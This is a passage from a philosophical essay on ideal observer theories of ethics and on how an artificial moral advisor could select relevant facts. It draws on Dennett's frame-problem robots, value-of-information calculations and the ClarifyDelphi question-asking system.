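Two items on Firth's own list limit what can move the observer without mentioning virtue. Jaśtal (2007), in *Teoria idealnego obserwatora a problem relatywizmu*, a Polish study of whether the theory leads to relativism, sets out how Firth defined them. A property is essentially particular if nobody can define it without a proper name or a word like "I" or "this". Being Ruth's brother is such a property, and being somebody's brother is not. A person has a particular interest in x if

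1. he desires x,
2. he believes that x has some essentially particular property P, and
3. he would not desire x, or would desire it less, if he did not believe that x had P.

A disinterested observer has no interests of this kind. Firth defined "dispassionate" in a parallel way, for emotions.

These rules sort influences by form, regardless of content, so they exclude less than one might expect. An observer who minded storms at Alpha Centauri because it was Alpha Centauri would break the rule against proper names. But the rule would allow him to disapprove of any lie told during a storm on the fifth planet of the star nearest to the liar's sun, because that description contains no names. It would also allow him to judge people more harshly for breaking promises to left-handed patients.

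The rule even allows some forms of racism. An observer might despise everyone with a certain skin colour without having any interest in particular persons as such. Omniscience would remove his contempt if it depended on a false belief, for example about these people's intelligence, but not if he simply dislikes them. In that case, only the requirement that he be otherwise normal could exclude him, and such contempt has been normal in many societies.

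Jaśtal thinks that even these formal rules assume too much. He cites Harrison, who asked in 1971 why the observer should treat two situations alike if they differ only in which individuals are involved. This looks like a moral question. On Firth's theory, the observer's reactions are supposed to settle moral questions, but here the observer's definition settles one before he has reacted to anything. Frank Chapman Sharp had proposed that what is right for one person is, by definition, right for anyone in the same circumstances. Jaśtal finds this too controversial to take for granted, and adds that even if it is true, we can still ask which general features of a situation are relevant.

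Firth can again reply that his list only records which judges people in fact dismiss. Jaśtal's additional point is harder to answer. If we define an impartial observer as one who isn't swayed by irrelevant facts, and irrelevant facts as those that don't sway the observer, we explain each notion by the other.

### Whether a normal mind can know everything

The rest depends on the observer being an otherwise normal human. In 1955 Brandt doubted that an omniscient being could be a normal human. Such a being could never be surprised, disappointed or anxious, and Brandt thought these feelings give human emotional life much of its character. An observer without them might have moral reactions quite different from ours.

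Part of what Ruth's neighbour feels is disappointment, because she had expected better of Ruth. The observer would not feel this, since it always expected what happened. This difference seems manageable, because someone who reads the history of a massacre for the second time is no longer surprised by it but condemns it just as strongly.

Suppose Ruth drove home drunk along an empty road and arrived safely. Most people would disapprove, partly because they imagine a child stepping into the road. Firth's ideal observer knows that no child was there, but he may still disapprove because he also knows that Ruth could not have been sure of this. However, normal people's disapproval of risky behaviour is mixed with fear of what might happen, and nobody knows how much of it would remain in an observer who is certain of every fact.

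### Brandt, Firth and Carson on disagreement

Brandt also argued that two ideal observers could have the same qualifications and still react differently. According to Jaśtal, he relied on research in anthropology and psychology that seemed to him to show that moral reactions vary from person to person. People from different cultures might still disagree even if they had the same information and no personal stake.

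If Brandt is right, omniscience alone cannot determine which facts are relevant. In the earlier example, Ruth promised her dying aunt that she would keep some letters and then burned them, though this could hurt nobody. One ideal observer could disapprove because he objects to breaking one's word even to the dead, while another could not mind because nobody suffered. The promise affects the first observer's reaction but not the second's, although they know exactly the same facts.

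Firth's formula also gives an awkward result in this case. Ruth acted wrongly only if every ideal observer would disapprove, and the second observer would not, so she did not act wrongly. Suppose that an act is permissible only if every ideal observer would contemplate it without disapproval. Then burning the letters was not permissible either, because the first observer disapproves.

Firth replied that no psychological or anthropological study could establish what Brandt needed. Researchers can only compare real people, all of whom are ignorant of many things, have interests of their own and sometimes fail to understand each other. Nobody can rule out that these defects fully explain the moral disagreements researchers find. As Jaśtal presents his view, Firth could accept that an observer's temperament affects his reactions. He assumed that people who were equally well informed, imaginative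 and impartial would become alike in every other respect that matters morally.

Firth is right that Brandt's evidence does not refute him, but the same limitation prevents anyone from confirming that ideal observers would agree. Jaśtal concludes that neither side can win, because we cannot test the theory and can only imagine the observer's reactions by extending our own. In practice, a person who applies Firth's analysis asks "How would I react if I were an ideal observer?", as Brandt maintained. Jaśtal still thinks Firth is right that people do not intend their everyday moral statements to be relative to themselves. On this reading, Firth starts from absolutism rather than deriving it from his analysis.

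Jaśtal takes an example from the philosopher Włodzimierz Galewicz, who pointed out that normal people fear both death and suffering. It is unclear how much of each fear an ideal observer should have. Suppose Daniel is dying, and a doctor is deciding whether to give him a treatment that would add a year to his life but cause him severe pain. One observer dreads death more than pain and another dreads pain more, both well within the normal range. They agree that the extra year and the pain are both relevant but disagree about which matters more. Since they already know every fact, more information cannot settle the disagreement.

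Jaśtal objects that a theorist could not specify the correct amount of fear without making a moral judgment. The theorist would also have to specify the observer's appetite for risk, his love of quiet and his tendency to depression, and nobody has a complete list of the traits that influence moral reactions. Campbell can avoid most of these problems because his observer's psychology is so simple. But then which facts matter depends almost entirely on the observer's benevolence, a trait Campbell himself chose to include.

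Thomas Carson described a middle position in 1984, in a passage that Ben-Moshe quotes. If all ideal observers would have the same attitudes on some moral issues but not on others, then some moral questions have an objectively correct answer and others do not. For example, all of them might condemn torture for fun but disagree about the aunt's letters. The victim's pain would then be relevant without qualification, but a promise to the dead only relative to some observers. Partial agreement seems more plausible than complete agreement or complete disagreement, because human temperaments have much in common but also vary a lot. But Carson's position gives us no way to tell which moral questions have an objectively correct answer.

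### Objections to full information

Other objections come from debates about a person's own good. According to some theories, what is good for Ruth is what she would want if she were fully informed. Brandt later defended such a theory, and its critics raised problems that may also affect an ideal observer who judges other people's acts.

David Velleman, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), argued that a fact can move us differently depending on how we represent it. A smoker may be unmoved by a statistic about lung cancer but throw away his cigarettes after seeing a photograph of a diseased lung. Requiring him to know the facts does not specify the form in which he should consider them.

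This applies to Firth's observer as much as to the smoker. Firth's partial answer is that his observer pictures everything as if he were perceiving it. But Daniel's afternoon looks different from his pillow than from the corridor, and nobody can perceive the fact that a thousand patients a year have no visitors. The observer could picture a thousand faces or think of the number, and the faces would probably move him more. If Firth chooses how the facts are presented, he influences which ones move the observer.

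In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati raised a related doubt about whether one person could fully appreciate all the different lives she might lead, since what people can appreciate depends on what they are like. Someone with the temperament to understand a monk's contentment may be unable to see what a gambler enjoys. Firth's observer has an even harder task, because he must understand the experiences of everyone an act affects. Jaśtal worries that an observer who identified fully with all of them might have no steady reaction of his own, because he would feel Ruth's enjoyment of the match and Daniel's misery in bed at the same time.

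Rosati also questioned why a person should accept the preferences of a fully informed self who may have become very unlike her. The objection matters for an account of Ruth's own good, which should have some connection to what Ruth is like. It is much less of a problem for Firth, because a judge of Ruth's conduct does not have to resemble her.

Robert Shope identified a different mistake in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy* (1978). Philosophers commit the conditional fallacy when they explain a fact in terms of what would happen under some condition but overlook that the condition would change the fact. Suppose Ruth is lost in a city. A map would be good for her, but if she were fully informed, she would know the way and not want one. A theory that equates her good with what she would want for herself if fully informed therefore implies that a map would not be good for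 her. The usual repair is to consider what the informed Ruth would want for the uninformed Ruth.

Firth's theory mostly avoids this fallacy because the observer does not take part in the situation he judges. If Ruth is lost, she is still lost even though he knows the way. The fallacy can return if it matters who knows about an act. Nobody ever found out that Ruth burned the letters, but if an ideal observer existed, somebody would know. The remedy is to have him consider the case as it actually is, without himself in it.

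In 2005, David Enoch asked the more basic question of why we should idealize the judge at all, which Ben-Moshe discusses at length. If we want to know the time, we prefer a watch that works properly, because the time does not depend on the watch. Similarly, we might want a judge to have all the facts so that he notices the ones that matter. Firth cannot give this reason, since in his theory facts matter only because they would move the observer.

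Enoch considers the reply that idealization fits the way people justify their opinions. For example, if someone praises lifelong solitude but turns out to have little idea what it is like, we stop trusting her on the subject. He rejects the reply because he thinks people who argue about morality aim at truths that do not depend on anyone's reactions. Ben-Moshe believes they aim at less than that, wanting only a standard that is not just an individual's or a group's approval and the ability to say that everyone might be mistaken. An idealized observer makes both possible.

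When the woman discovers how lonely a life of solitude is, she will probably say that she had overlooked something important. To Enoch, this suggests that the loneliness was important independently of anyone's reaction. Firth could instead interpret her as saying that it would have moved an ideal observer all along. Both interpretations fit her words, so the example does not seem to show which is correct.

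### A standard out of human reach

Even if the observer's reactions determine which facts matter, those reactions may depend on subtle and distant effects that no human can trace. Distinguishing a standard of rightness from a way of deciding what to do therefore answers only part of Sayre-McCord's complaint.

Kawall accepts that people will be unable to learn some of the facts. An act can have consequences that nobody could foresee, and a very good liar may hide his motives from everyone. Kawall regards this as a human limitation, not a defect in the theory.

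He also denies that we would be unfairly blamed when we cannot predict the observer's reaction. An omniscient observer knows how little Ruth knew, and can approve of what she did as justified even if it was not right. An act can also be right but deserve no credit. In one of Kawall's examples, you promise to meet a friend for lunch, forget, and happen to choose the same restaurant. So a fact may be relevant to one moral question and irrelevant to another. Your forgetting the promise doesn't affect whether your friend had company at lunch, but it matters a great deal to whether he should thank you for coming.

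Hume's alternative, as Sayre-McCord reconstructs it, is the general point of view. Here we judge a person's character by our sympathy with the people in her "narrow circle", correcting for our own distance from them. We consider how such a character tends to affect people and ignore its actual effects. To judge Ruth's unreliability, we would think about her friends and family and how unreliable people usually affect those around them. We would ignore the fact that her absence happened to let Daniel get some sleep.

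Hume therefore makes moral judgment easier by adopting a relevance criterion, though Kawall doubts that it becomes much easier. If we may judge a person's character only by generally available evidence, hypocrites will deceive us, and if we need to know her real motives, we again need to know more than people usually do. It is also unclear who belongs to the narrow circle. Hume thought that a politician's circle could include a whole nation, and Kawall wonders what determines a circle's size, suggesting that an ideal observer's judgments might. Finally, two people can disagree about which of them has taken up the general point of view, just as they can about the ideal observer's reactions. Kawall concludes that changing standards has no advantage.

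That conclusion is too strong. Two people who consider only Ruth's friends and family have less to disagree about than two who try to trace the effects of her conduct on everyone forever. The better objection is Kawall's other one, that the general point of view is easier to reach only insofar as it leaves out relevant facts. If a factory owner is generous to his family and workers but poisons a river that strangers drink from a hundred miles away, we would want to take the strangers into account. A manageable relevance criterion is useful, but somebody has to defend what it leaves out.

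### Smith's impartial spectator and the slaveholder

Ben-Moshe looks for a judge who is within human reach and can still correct a whole society. He starts from Adam Smith's account of how people approve and disapprove. When Ruth's neighbour hears that Daniel is hurt, she imagines lying in bed with his injuries. If she would feel much as he does, she approves of his feeling. If Daniel were plotting to burn down Ruth's house, the neighbour could not share his anger and would disapprove of it.

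People also judge themselves as others judge them. They soon notice that some of their judges are badly informed and that others have something to gain. Because they want to deserve praise and not merely receive it, they begin to imagine a bystander who is well informed and has nothing to gain. Smith called this bystander the impartial spectator and identified him with conscience. Most people can take up his position, at least roughly.

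A spectator formed in this way may share his society's prejudices. In a slaveholding society, he might settle a dispute between two slaveholders fairly. He would consider the interests of "all concerned", but he would take that to mean only the slaveholders. Ben-Moshe therefore distinguishes this *societal* impartial spectator from a *universal* one, who considers everyone affected by an act. The universal spectator allows many local customs. Smith noted that manners highly esteemed in Russia might seem barbarous at the French court. On Ben-Moshe's view, both countries can be right about their own manners, but neither can be right to permit slavery or genocide.

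Ben-Moshe describes how a slaveholder could get from one spectator to the other:

1. He learns more about the people he has enslaved, and imagines himself in their situation.
2. His conscience begins to take their interests into account.
3. He becomes better able to imagine being one of them in that situation, with their feelings and point of view.
4. He comes to see them as fellow human beings whose interests count as much as his own.

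John Newton, an English captain of slave ships who became an abolitionist, illustrates how this might happen. In an essay of 1788 he attacked false beliefs that people used to defend the trade. He told those who called Africans savages that he had often slept in their towns, in a house full of trade goods with only a mat for a door, more safely than he could have in London. When told that African parents commonly sold their own children, he answered that he had never heard of a single case. He also appealed to his readers' sympathy by describing how a crewman threw a baby overboard because its crying kept him awake, and he trusted that any tender mother would pity the Africans. Ben-Moshe does not claim that Newton reached the universal standpoint, and grants that Newton's conversion to Christianity in 1748 may explain part of the change.

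Newton's essay shows that correct information can weaken the case for slavery. But he must have learned how safe those towns were while he was still trading in them, since the house was full of his goods. So he seems to have had some of the most telling facts well before he condemned the trade, and to have changed only in how he responded to them. A slaveholder could likewise know exactly how much his slaves suffer and still not regard their suffering as a reason to free them. He and an abolitionist would then disagree about whose suffering counts, and they could still disagree even if both knew every fact.

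To avoid settling that disagreement by definition, Ben-Moshe assumes only that people associate morality with impartiality, and he leaves open how many people the impartiality covers. Even the slaveholder wants an impartial judge for his quarrels with other slaveholders. According to Ben-Moshe, the spectator's impartiality comes to cover everyone because the spectator is an imaginary person who could be anybody and represents no particular society.

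This argument moves too quickly from who is judging to whose interests count. A judge who belongs to no society could still ignore the interests of slaves, as the racist observer did. Ben-Moshe has a better argument from sympathy. If the spectator can imagine being the slaveholder, he can also imagine being the slave, and it would be arbitrary to stop at the people his society respects. But one can also imagine being a frightened pig, at least to some extent. Ben-Moshe's universal spectator considers the interests of all people, so he could know everything a pig feels on its way to slaughter and still not count it. Campbell's benevolent observer, knowing the same facts, would count the pig's feelings because he cares about all conscious creatures.

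## Why a working system must choose its facts before it judges

Ben-Moshe's spectator and Campbell's observer may differ over whether a pig's feelings count, but both know what the pig feels. A program that advises shoppers on bacon starts with no information about any particular pig. Somebody has to enter the facts or connect the program to a source where it can look them up, and every lookup takes time or money. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that their artificial moral advisor therefore needs a criterion for selecting information, which Firth's observer does not need.

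An omniscient observer's reaction comes first, and a fact is morally relevant if it makes a difference to that reaction. An artificial observer needs some facts before it can react at all. Suppose Daniel's wife asks such a system whether Ruth was wrong to skip the hospital visit. It could search Daniel's phone records, Ruth's diary, the visiting hours or the football results. If Daniel telephoned on Saturday to release Ruth from her promise, that call probably settles the matter. But before searching, the system has no information about whether he called, and can at most estimate that he might have and that a call would be important. Firth's theory sorts facts by relevance, but this system has to sort questions, and whether Daniel released Ruth is a good question even if the answer turns out to be no.

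Deciding when to stop adding facts is just as hard. Vaccarino Bremner's *Practical judgment as reflective judgment* (2022) discusses a sequence from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy in which each new fact reverses the verdict. Causing someone pain is wrong. If the pain is a legal punishment for a recognized offence, causing it is not wrong. If the conviction was unjust, it is wrong again. A system that stops after the second fact gives the opposite verdict from one that stops after the first or the third, and nothing in the first two facts indicates that there is a third.

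Medieval Catholic casuists, who reasoned about morality by comparing cases, tried to miss nothing by asking about every act who did it, to whom, where, when, why, how and by what means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) describes this method as extreme. The questions organize the search for facts but hardly limit it, because a single question can have many true answers. "Where did Daniel wait?" could be answered with the hospital, the third floor, the bed by the window or a point forty metres above sea level.

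### Dennett's robots

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1984), in *Cognitive Wheels*, illustrated the difficulty with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon, and R1 pulls the wagon out of the room to save the battery. R1's memory contains the fact that the bomb is on the wagon, but its planning program never infers that the bomb will come along.

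The designers conclude that a robot must consider the side effects of its actions, so they build R1D1, which deduces them one by one. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 starts to prove that the wheels will make more turns than there are wheels on the wagon.

The third robot, R2D1, is designed to label each implication relevant or irrelevant. It is still sitting outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, when its bomb goes off too.

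R2D1 is the most instructive of the three robots for anyone who wants to build an artificial observer, because its labels may all be correct. It fails because it must examine every item to label it. A definition of moral relevance that compares every combination of facts would fail in the same way if used as a search method, even if it identified the relevant facts correctly.

The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had coined the term "frame problem" for something narrower. If a program reasons by logical deduction, somebody has to specify what each action leaves unchanged, for example that a blue box is still blue after a robot moves it. A general rule that blue things stay blue would fail, because somebody may paint them. So each property needs a statement for each kind of action, and a world with 20 properties and 10 kinds of action may need 200 statements. In comments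 on Dennett's paper, McCarthy (1985) held that formal non-monotonic reasoning had "essentially solved" this version of the problem. Reasoning is non-monotonic if a new premise can cancel an earlier conclusion, as the unjust conviction does in Dancy's sequence. A program that reasons this way can assume that the box is still blue until it receives information to the contrary.

Dennett was more interested in the wider problem of finding the right piece of knowledge in time to use it. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes this as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" can be sensitive to relevance that depends on context. Better knowledge does not remove the difficulty. Dennett imagines that R1D1 has perfect probabilities for all the detectable effects of its actions, including a 0.7864 chance that the wheels will make an audible noise, a 0.999996 chance that there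 will be no live elephants in the room, and a 0.997 chance that the bomb will stay on the wagon. The robot still has to find the last of these numbers among all the others. It faces a practical version of Walker's question about what would be salient to a God who sees everything, but it also has a deadline.

Dennett concluded that a robot needs to be a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows", without first examining what it ignores. One approach at the time was to give programs stereotyped scenarios, which Marvin Minsky called frames and Roger Schank called scripts. A script for broken promises might make a program check whether the person remembered the promise, whether an emergency intervened and whether the other party had released her, but the program would never consider the bricks in the hospital. Dennett thought such programs did well as long as the world matched their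 stereotypes, but could not recover gracefully when it did not, and had to wait for a designer to add the missing case.

His pessimism about machines now looks partly dated, because a current language model given a description of the wagon will normally point out that the bomb comes out too, though its training text very probably includes Dennett's story. But his distinction between having a fact and using it still applies to any system with more information than it can process.

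### The frame problem in ethics

Cognitive scientists often treat thinking as the manipulation of mental representations according to the kind of rules one could write into a computer program. The frame problem is a persistent difficulty for that picture. In *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, Horgan and Timmons (2009) argue that the lessons of this problem support the view that no set of exceptionless general principles fully captures what morality requires, and that people can master morality without such a set.

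The second claim seems safer. If people find relevant facts without running through exceptionless rules, their moral competence cannot consist in running through them. The first claim is more ambitious, because a principle could be true without exception and still be useless for finding facts. Suppose the right act is always the one that produces the most welfare. R1D1 could store this principle and would still be calculating the turns of the wheels when the bomb went off, because every effect on anyone's welfare matters and the principle does not specify which effects to check first.

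Even a correct moral theory would therefore not be a complete relevance criterion for an artificial observer. The designers would still need a way to direct its search for facts.

Kantian philosophers have faced this problem for decades. Kant's categorical imperative tests a maxim, roughly the intention on which a person acts, by asking whether everyone could act on it. Someone must formulate the maxim before the test can begin, and in doing so decides which features of the situation to mention. Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that the result depends heavily on this choice. In an example that Vaccarino Bremner retells, a man puts poison into the water supply of a house in order to kill a group of Nazis. One can truthfully describe what he does as moving his arm, operating a pump, replenishing the water supply or poisoning the inhabitants. A maxim about moving one's arm passes the test, because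 everyone could do that, but a maxim about fatally poisoning people in a house gets a different result.

Barbara Herman's answer is that people approach a situation with "rules of moral salience", which help them recognize "the moral marks of their actions and circumstances" before they apply any test. Herman says these are rules for reading a situation, not moral rules themselves. People acquire them through upbringing and moral training. A well-brought-up visitor to the hospital notices that Daniel keeps looking at the door. She avoids R2D1's mistake because she doesn't consider the curtains and then dismiss them.

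The drawback is that Herman's rules, as Vaccarino Bremner explains, are contingent and depend on culture and education. A slaveholder's upbringing may have made him quick to notice an insult to another slaveholder and slow to notice a slave's grief. He could then sincerely apply an excellent moral principle to a description of his household that leaves out the grief. Herman tries to connect her rules to Kant's idea that we are all conscious of ourselves as moral agents, but Vaccarino Bremner finds little support for this in Kant's text.

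Her own proposal relies on what Kant called reflective judgment. Judgment ordinarily places a particular case under a rule one already has. Reflective judgment starts with a case that fits no available rule, so one has to form a new concept or revise an old rule. On this view, what we find salient can change our principles, as well as the reverse. This is attractive in the slaveholder's case because he might begin to notice the grief and then revise his principles. But it doesn't explain what would make him notice it, and an artificial observer may also have no record of the grief.

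Onora O'Neill, another Kantian, denies that noticing is part of practical judgment. If we do not notice that one child is bullying another, we cannot consider whether to intervene, but once we notice, we still have to decide. For her, moral salience is an "early warning system". Vaccarino Bremner replies that seeing the scene as bullying rather than teasing already suggests what to do about it. This reply is especially convincing for a computer system. Suppose a school uses software that recommends how to respond to incidents, and a teacher has to select "teasing" or "bullying" from a menu. The menu's designer and the teacher have done much of the judging before the software starts.

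A designer could avoid relying on anybody's upbringing by giving the system a written list of morally relevant features. Bernard Gert, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls one of the most developed, wrote such a list for deciding when people may break a moral rule. One of his questions is whether the person broke the rule intentionally or only knowingly. For example, a doctor who gives a dying patient morphine for pain, knowing that it may shorten the patient's life, does not intend the patient's death. Some philosophers think this distinction matters a great deal and others think it doesn't matter morally, so they would disagree about whether the system should consider it. A written list still depends on the designer's moral assumptions, although it makes them visible.

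### What it is worth to find out

Decision theory gives a more systematic way to decide when to look something up. Giubilini and Savulescu mention a shopper who wants to buy free-range eggs but has no time in the supermarket to find out which ones really are. Suppose she can buy eggs A, which are labelled free-range, or eggs B, which she knows are ordinary and rates at 5. Eggs A are worth 10 to her if the label is true and 0 if it is false, because she would then be paying a cheat. She thinks the probability that the label is true is 0.6.

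| What she does | Value if the label is true (probability 0.6) | Value if it is false (probability 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys eggs B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Buys eggs A without checking | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Checks the label, then buys the better eggs | 10 | 5 | 8 |

Without checking, her best choice is eggs A, with an expected value of 6. If she checks, she will buy eggs A when the label is true and eggs B when it is false, which gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. The check is worth up to 2. If it takes ten seconds on her phone, she should do it. If she would have to drive to the farm, and she rates the trouble at 3, she should buy eggs A without checking.

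A shopper who doesn't care about hens values eggs A the same whether or not the label is true. Checking the label could never change what he buys, so the check is worth nothing to him. The label, the farm and the probability are the same for both shoppers. Only how much the hens matter to them differs, and that determines whether the label is worth checking. A program that uses this method to decide what to look up needs weights for how much things matter before it has the facts.

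The weights also determine how certain a shopper needs to be before she acts. If the first shopper is 95 per cent sure of the label, checking is worth only 0.25 to her, and she can reasonably skip it. But suppose she comes to believe that hens on farms with false labels suffer terribly, and rates eggs from such a farm at −100. At the same probability, eggs A are now worth 4.5 to her without a check, so she would buy eggs B, which are worth 5. Checking gives 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 5 = 9.75, an improvement of 4.75, which is nineteen times what checking was worth before.

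The method can also stop too early if it is applied to one question at a time. Suppose that eggs A are worth 10 if both the hens go outdoors and the farm does not kill its male chicks, and 0 otherwise. Each condition independently has an even chance of holding. Eggs A then have an expected value of 2.5, so the shopper would buy eggs B. If she checks only whether the hens go outdoors, good news raises the expected value of eggs A to 5, which is no better than eggs B, so the check is worth nothing. Checking only the chicks is worth nothing for the same reason. But checking both raises the expected value of her choice to 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.25, so the two checks together are worth 1.25. Firth's example of the engaged man who marries someone else is similar, because neither fact matters without the other.

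To be safe, a program would have to work out the value of every combination of questions. Twenty questions, like twenty facts, have far too many combinations for this, and the program would end up like R2D1, still outside the room working through its list. In practice, it needs shortcuts that pick out a few promising questions without evaluating the rest. These shortcuts serve the same purpose as Herman's rules of moral salience.

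Some people will object to assigning numerical values to moral considerations. A shopper may instead believe that nobody should buy eggs from a cruel farm if a minute's checking would have revealed the cruelty. She needs no expected values, but she still uses a moral principle to decide what to check. A rule with no moral content, such as "stop after ten searches", limits the amount of searching but doesn't determine which ten searches to make. If the program begins with the price, size and colour of the eggs, it may stop before it checks how the hens are treated.

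### A system that learned which question to ask

A system can also get its facts by asking the user. In the same comments on Dennett, McCarthy distinguished improving a robot's design from telling it a relevant fact, and noted that someone who only tells it facts need not understand much about how it works. But that person must know which facts the system lacks, unless the system can ask for them.

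Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ClarifyDelphi*, trained a system to choose which questions to ask. The system is old for the field, but it used an explicit formula for what makes a question good, so we can see exactly how it chose. It was added to Delphi, a language model that rated short descriptions of actions as bad, ok or good. Offering someone a cup of coffee is normally fine, and offering it to a toddler is not, but Delphi judged each description as given, without asking who the coffee was for.

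Pyatkin and colleagues began by collecting questions. They showed 6,425 situations to crowdworkers, five for each situation, and asked them to imagine that a colleague wanted advice about it. Each worker wrote a question whose answer would help. A language model trained on these questions learned to produce similar ones. The next stage improved them by trial and error:

1. The model produces a question about a situation, such as "Who did you offer it to?"
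2. A second model invents two answers, one that should strengthen the usual verdict ("a colleague") and one that should weaken it ("a toddler").
3. A third model combines each answer with the original situation in a single description.
4. Delphi assigns probabilities to bad, ok and good for each of the two descriptions.
5. The further apart the two sets of probabilities are, the larger the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the first model so that it produces more questions of the kind that earn large rewards.

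A question such as "When did you offer it?" receives little reward, because Delphi's verdict on offering the coffee is much the same whatever the answer. Delphi's verdict here takes the place of the ideal observer's reaction.

The reward in step 5 is a quantity called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two sets of probabilities P and Q, it is

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½ (H(P) + H(Q)),

where M is the average of P and Q, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. To keep the numbers simple, suppose there are only two verdicts, "wrong" and "not wrong". If one answer puts the probability of "wrong" at 0.9 and the other puts it at 0.2, the average is 0.55. The entropies are 0.993 for the average and 0.469 and 0.722 for the two answers, so the divergence is about 0.40 bits. If the answers put the probability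 at 0.9 and 0.85, the divergence is only about 0.004 bits.

This measure differs from the value of information in the egg example in three ways. First, it does not depend on how likely the answers are. "Was the coffee poisoned?" could earn a large reward, although almost nobody who asks for advice about coffee has poisoned it. Second, it does not depend on how much is at stake, so a shift from "not wrong" to "wrong" counts the same whether the wrong is a snub or a murder. Third, it does not depend on whether the verdict changes. Two answers that put the probability of "wrong" at 0.55 and 0.45 lead to opposite verdicts but have a divergence of 0.007 bits, while two that put it at 0.99 and 0.6 lead to the same verdict and have a divergence of about 0.21 bits.

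Pyatkin and colleagues tested the questions on 500 new situations. They first removed questions that at least two raters found irrelevant or uninformative. For the remaining questions, raters judged the situation and then said whether they could think of one answer that would support their judgment and another that would reverse it. ClarifyDelphi's questions scored 0.44 for allowing both kinds of answer, compared with 0.34 for the same model without the reward training. A simple alternative that always asked a "why" question scored 0.37, which suggests that moral judgments often depend on motives.

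A further comparison shows the limits of the reward. One rival system generated questions with 14 different opening words and chose the one with the greatest divergence. Answers to its questions reversed Delphi's verdict 33 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for ClarifyDelphi's. But human raters gave its questions a score of only 0.35, so the questions that affected Delphi most were not the ones that people found most likely to change their minds. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that Delphi's probabilities were not always reliable and that relying on them too heavily could spread its errors.

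The system's questions were also biased towards the person who acted. Its "why" questions were mostly about that person's motives, and it asked less often about the point of view of the person affected. On hearing about Ruth, it would probably have asked why she went to the match before it asked how long Daniel waited. Pyatkin and colleagues limited each conversation to three turns for mainly practical rather than moral reasons, because after that the combined descriptions became clumsy and the questions repetitive. They did find that the first two questions usually covered the most important missing facts.

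Every stage of this work depended on people's judgments. Delphi learned from 1.7 million examples of what people find acceptable in everyday life. Crowdworkers from a group of 145 wrote the questions on which the first model was based, and workers from the same group rated the results. Most of the workers who produced the training data lived in the United States, and Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that the system represents only Western, particularly American, perspectives.

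Even within this group, more than one worker wrote exactly the same question in only 10 per cent of the situations. One worker asked whether someone who tips decently had received good service, and another asked whether the person could afford to tip. These questions reflect different ideas about what tipping is for.

A larger problem is that the method can miss questions that nobody in the group would think important. If Delphi had learned from slaveholders, a slave's grief might have made no difference to its verdicts. Training would then have discouraged questions about the grief, because they would have earned no reward. Raters from the same society would have seen nothing wrong with the result. So the method can teach a system to find the facts that matter to the people whose judgments it learned from, but it cannot show that those people care about the right things.

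### Criteria that nobody wrote down

Most current systems have no formula like ClarifyDelphi's for what makes a moral question worth asking. A general-purpose language model first learns to continue text, and developers then train it further, partly on ratings of its answers by people or other models. If raters prefer an answer about Ruth that mentions Daniel's wait to one that mentions the parking, the model becomes more likely to mention waits. Its criterion of relevance consists of many such tendencies, and nobody can look it up the way they can look up Gert's list. A developer can add instructions, for example to check whether the other person released someone from a promise, but each instruction covers only the cases its author thought of, much like one of Schank's scripts.

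The person who describes the case also chooses facts. Ruth's brother might tell a language model that she missed a hospital visit for a match she had been looking forward to for months. If the model answers at once, its judgment relies on the facts he chose. It can generate questions for him first, as ClarifyDelphi would, but then its training determines which questions it generates.

Many systems also search a collection of documents and pass the results to the language model. In a common method, a program cuts the documents into short passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar content have similar numbers. It converts the question in the same way and retrieves, say, the five passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Its criterion is similarity to the question, and its stopping rule is to stop at five passages.

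Similarity is often a good guide, but it can miss the morally decisive fact. Suppose the question is "Was it wrong of Ruth to miss her hospital visit on Sunday?" and the collection contains Daniel's messages and some hospital notices. The message in which Ruth promises to visit the hospital on Sunday will rank high, and a notice about Sunday visiting hours may too. A message from Daniel that reads "Don't worry about the weekend, my sister is coming after all" shares almost no words with the question and could easily rank sixth. If the language model receives only the top five passages, it would then judge that Ruth did wrong, even though all five are accurate.

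A better query, such as "Did Daniel tell Ruth that she need not come?", would probably find the message. In many systems the language model writes the queries itself and can search again after reading the results, which helps a great deal. But to write that query, the model must already treat a release from a promise as worth looking for, so the choice of facts again depends on tendencies acquired in training.

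The difficulty is greater if the system searches for similar cases to use as precedents, as the casuists did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether a contract with a surrogate mother is more like hiring a babysitter, which most people accept, or paying a prostitute, which many do not. Both similarities are real, since the contract concerns the care of a child and also involves payment for the intimate use of someone's body. People who disagree about surrogacy often disagree about which similarity matters more. A search program that ranks one precedent above the other favors one side of that disagreement before the language model processes either case.

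## Letting the user's values choose the facts

Giubilini and Savulescu would let the user decide which similarity matters in a case like surrogacy. Their artificial moral advisor collects the facts that bear on values its user already holds. They have in mind people who know what they care about but not which option serves it. Someone who wants her paper cup recycled, for example, may not know what it is made of or where the rubbish from the nearest bin goes.

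### How the advisor would work

The advisor works in four steps:

1. It asks users for their values, or infers them from answers to questions about cases.
2. It gathers the facts those values call for.
3. It ranks the options by how well they satisfy the values.
4. It recommends the best option, and can list the others in order.

Most people have no moral theory to enter in step 1, and Giubilini and Savulescu do not expect them to have one. When a user looks for a restaurant, the advisor could offer her a list of considerations, such as animal welfare or fair trade, and remember which ones she picks. It could also ask what she thinks is right in various circumstances and work out rules from her answers. A user who wants to be a good Catholic could choose a version set up by a Catholic expert.

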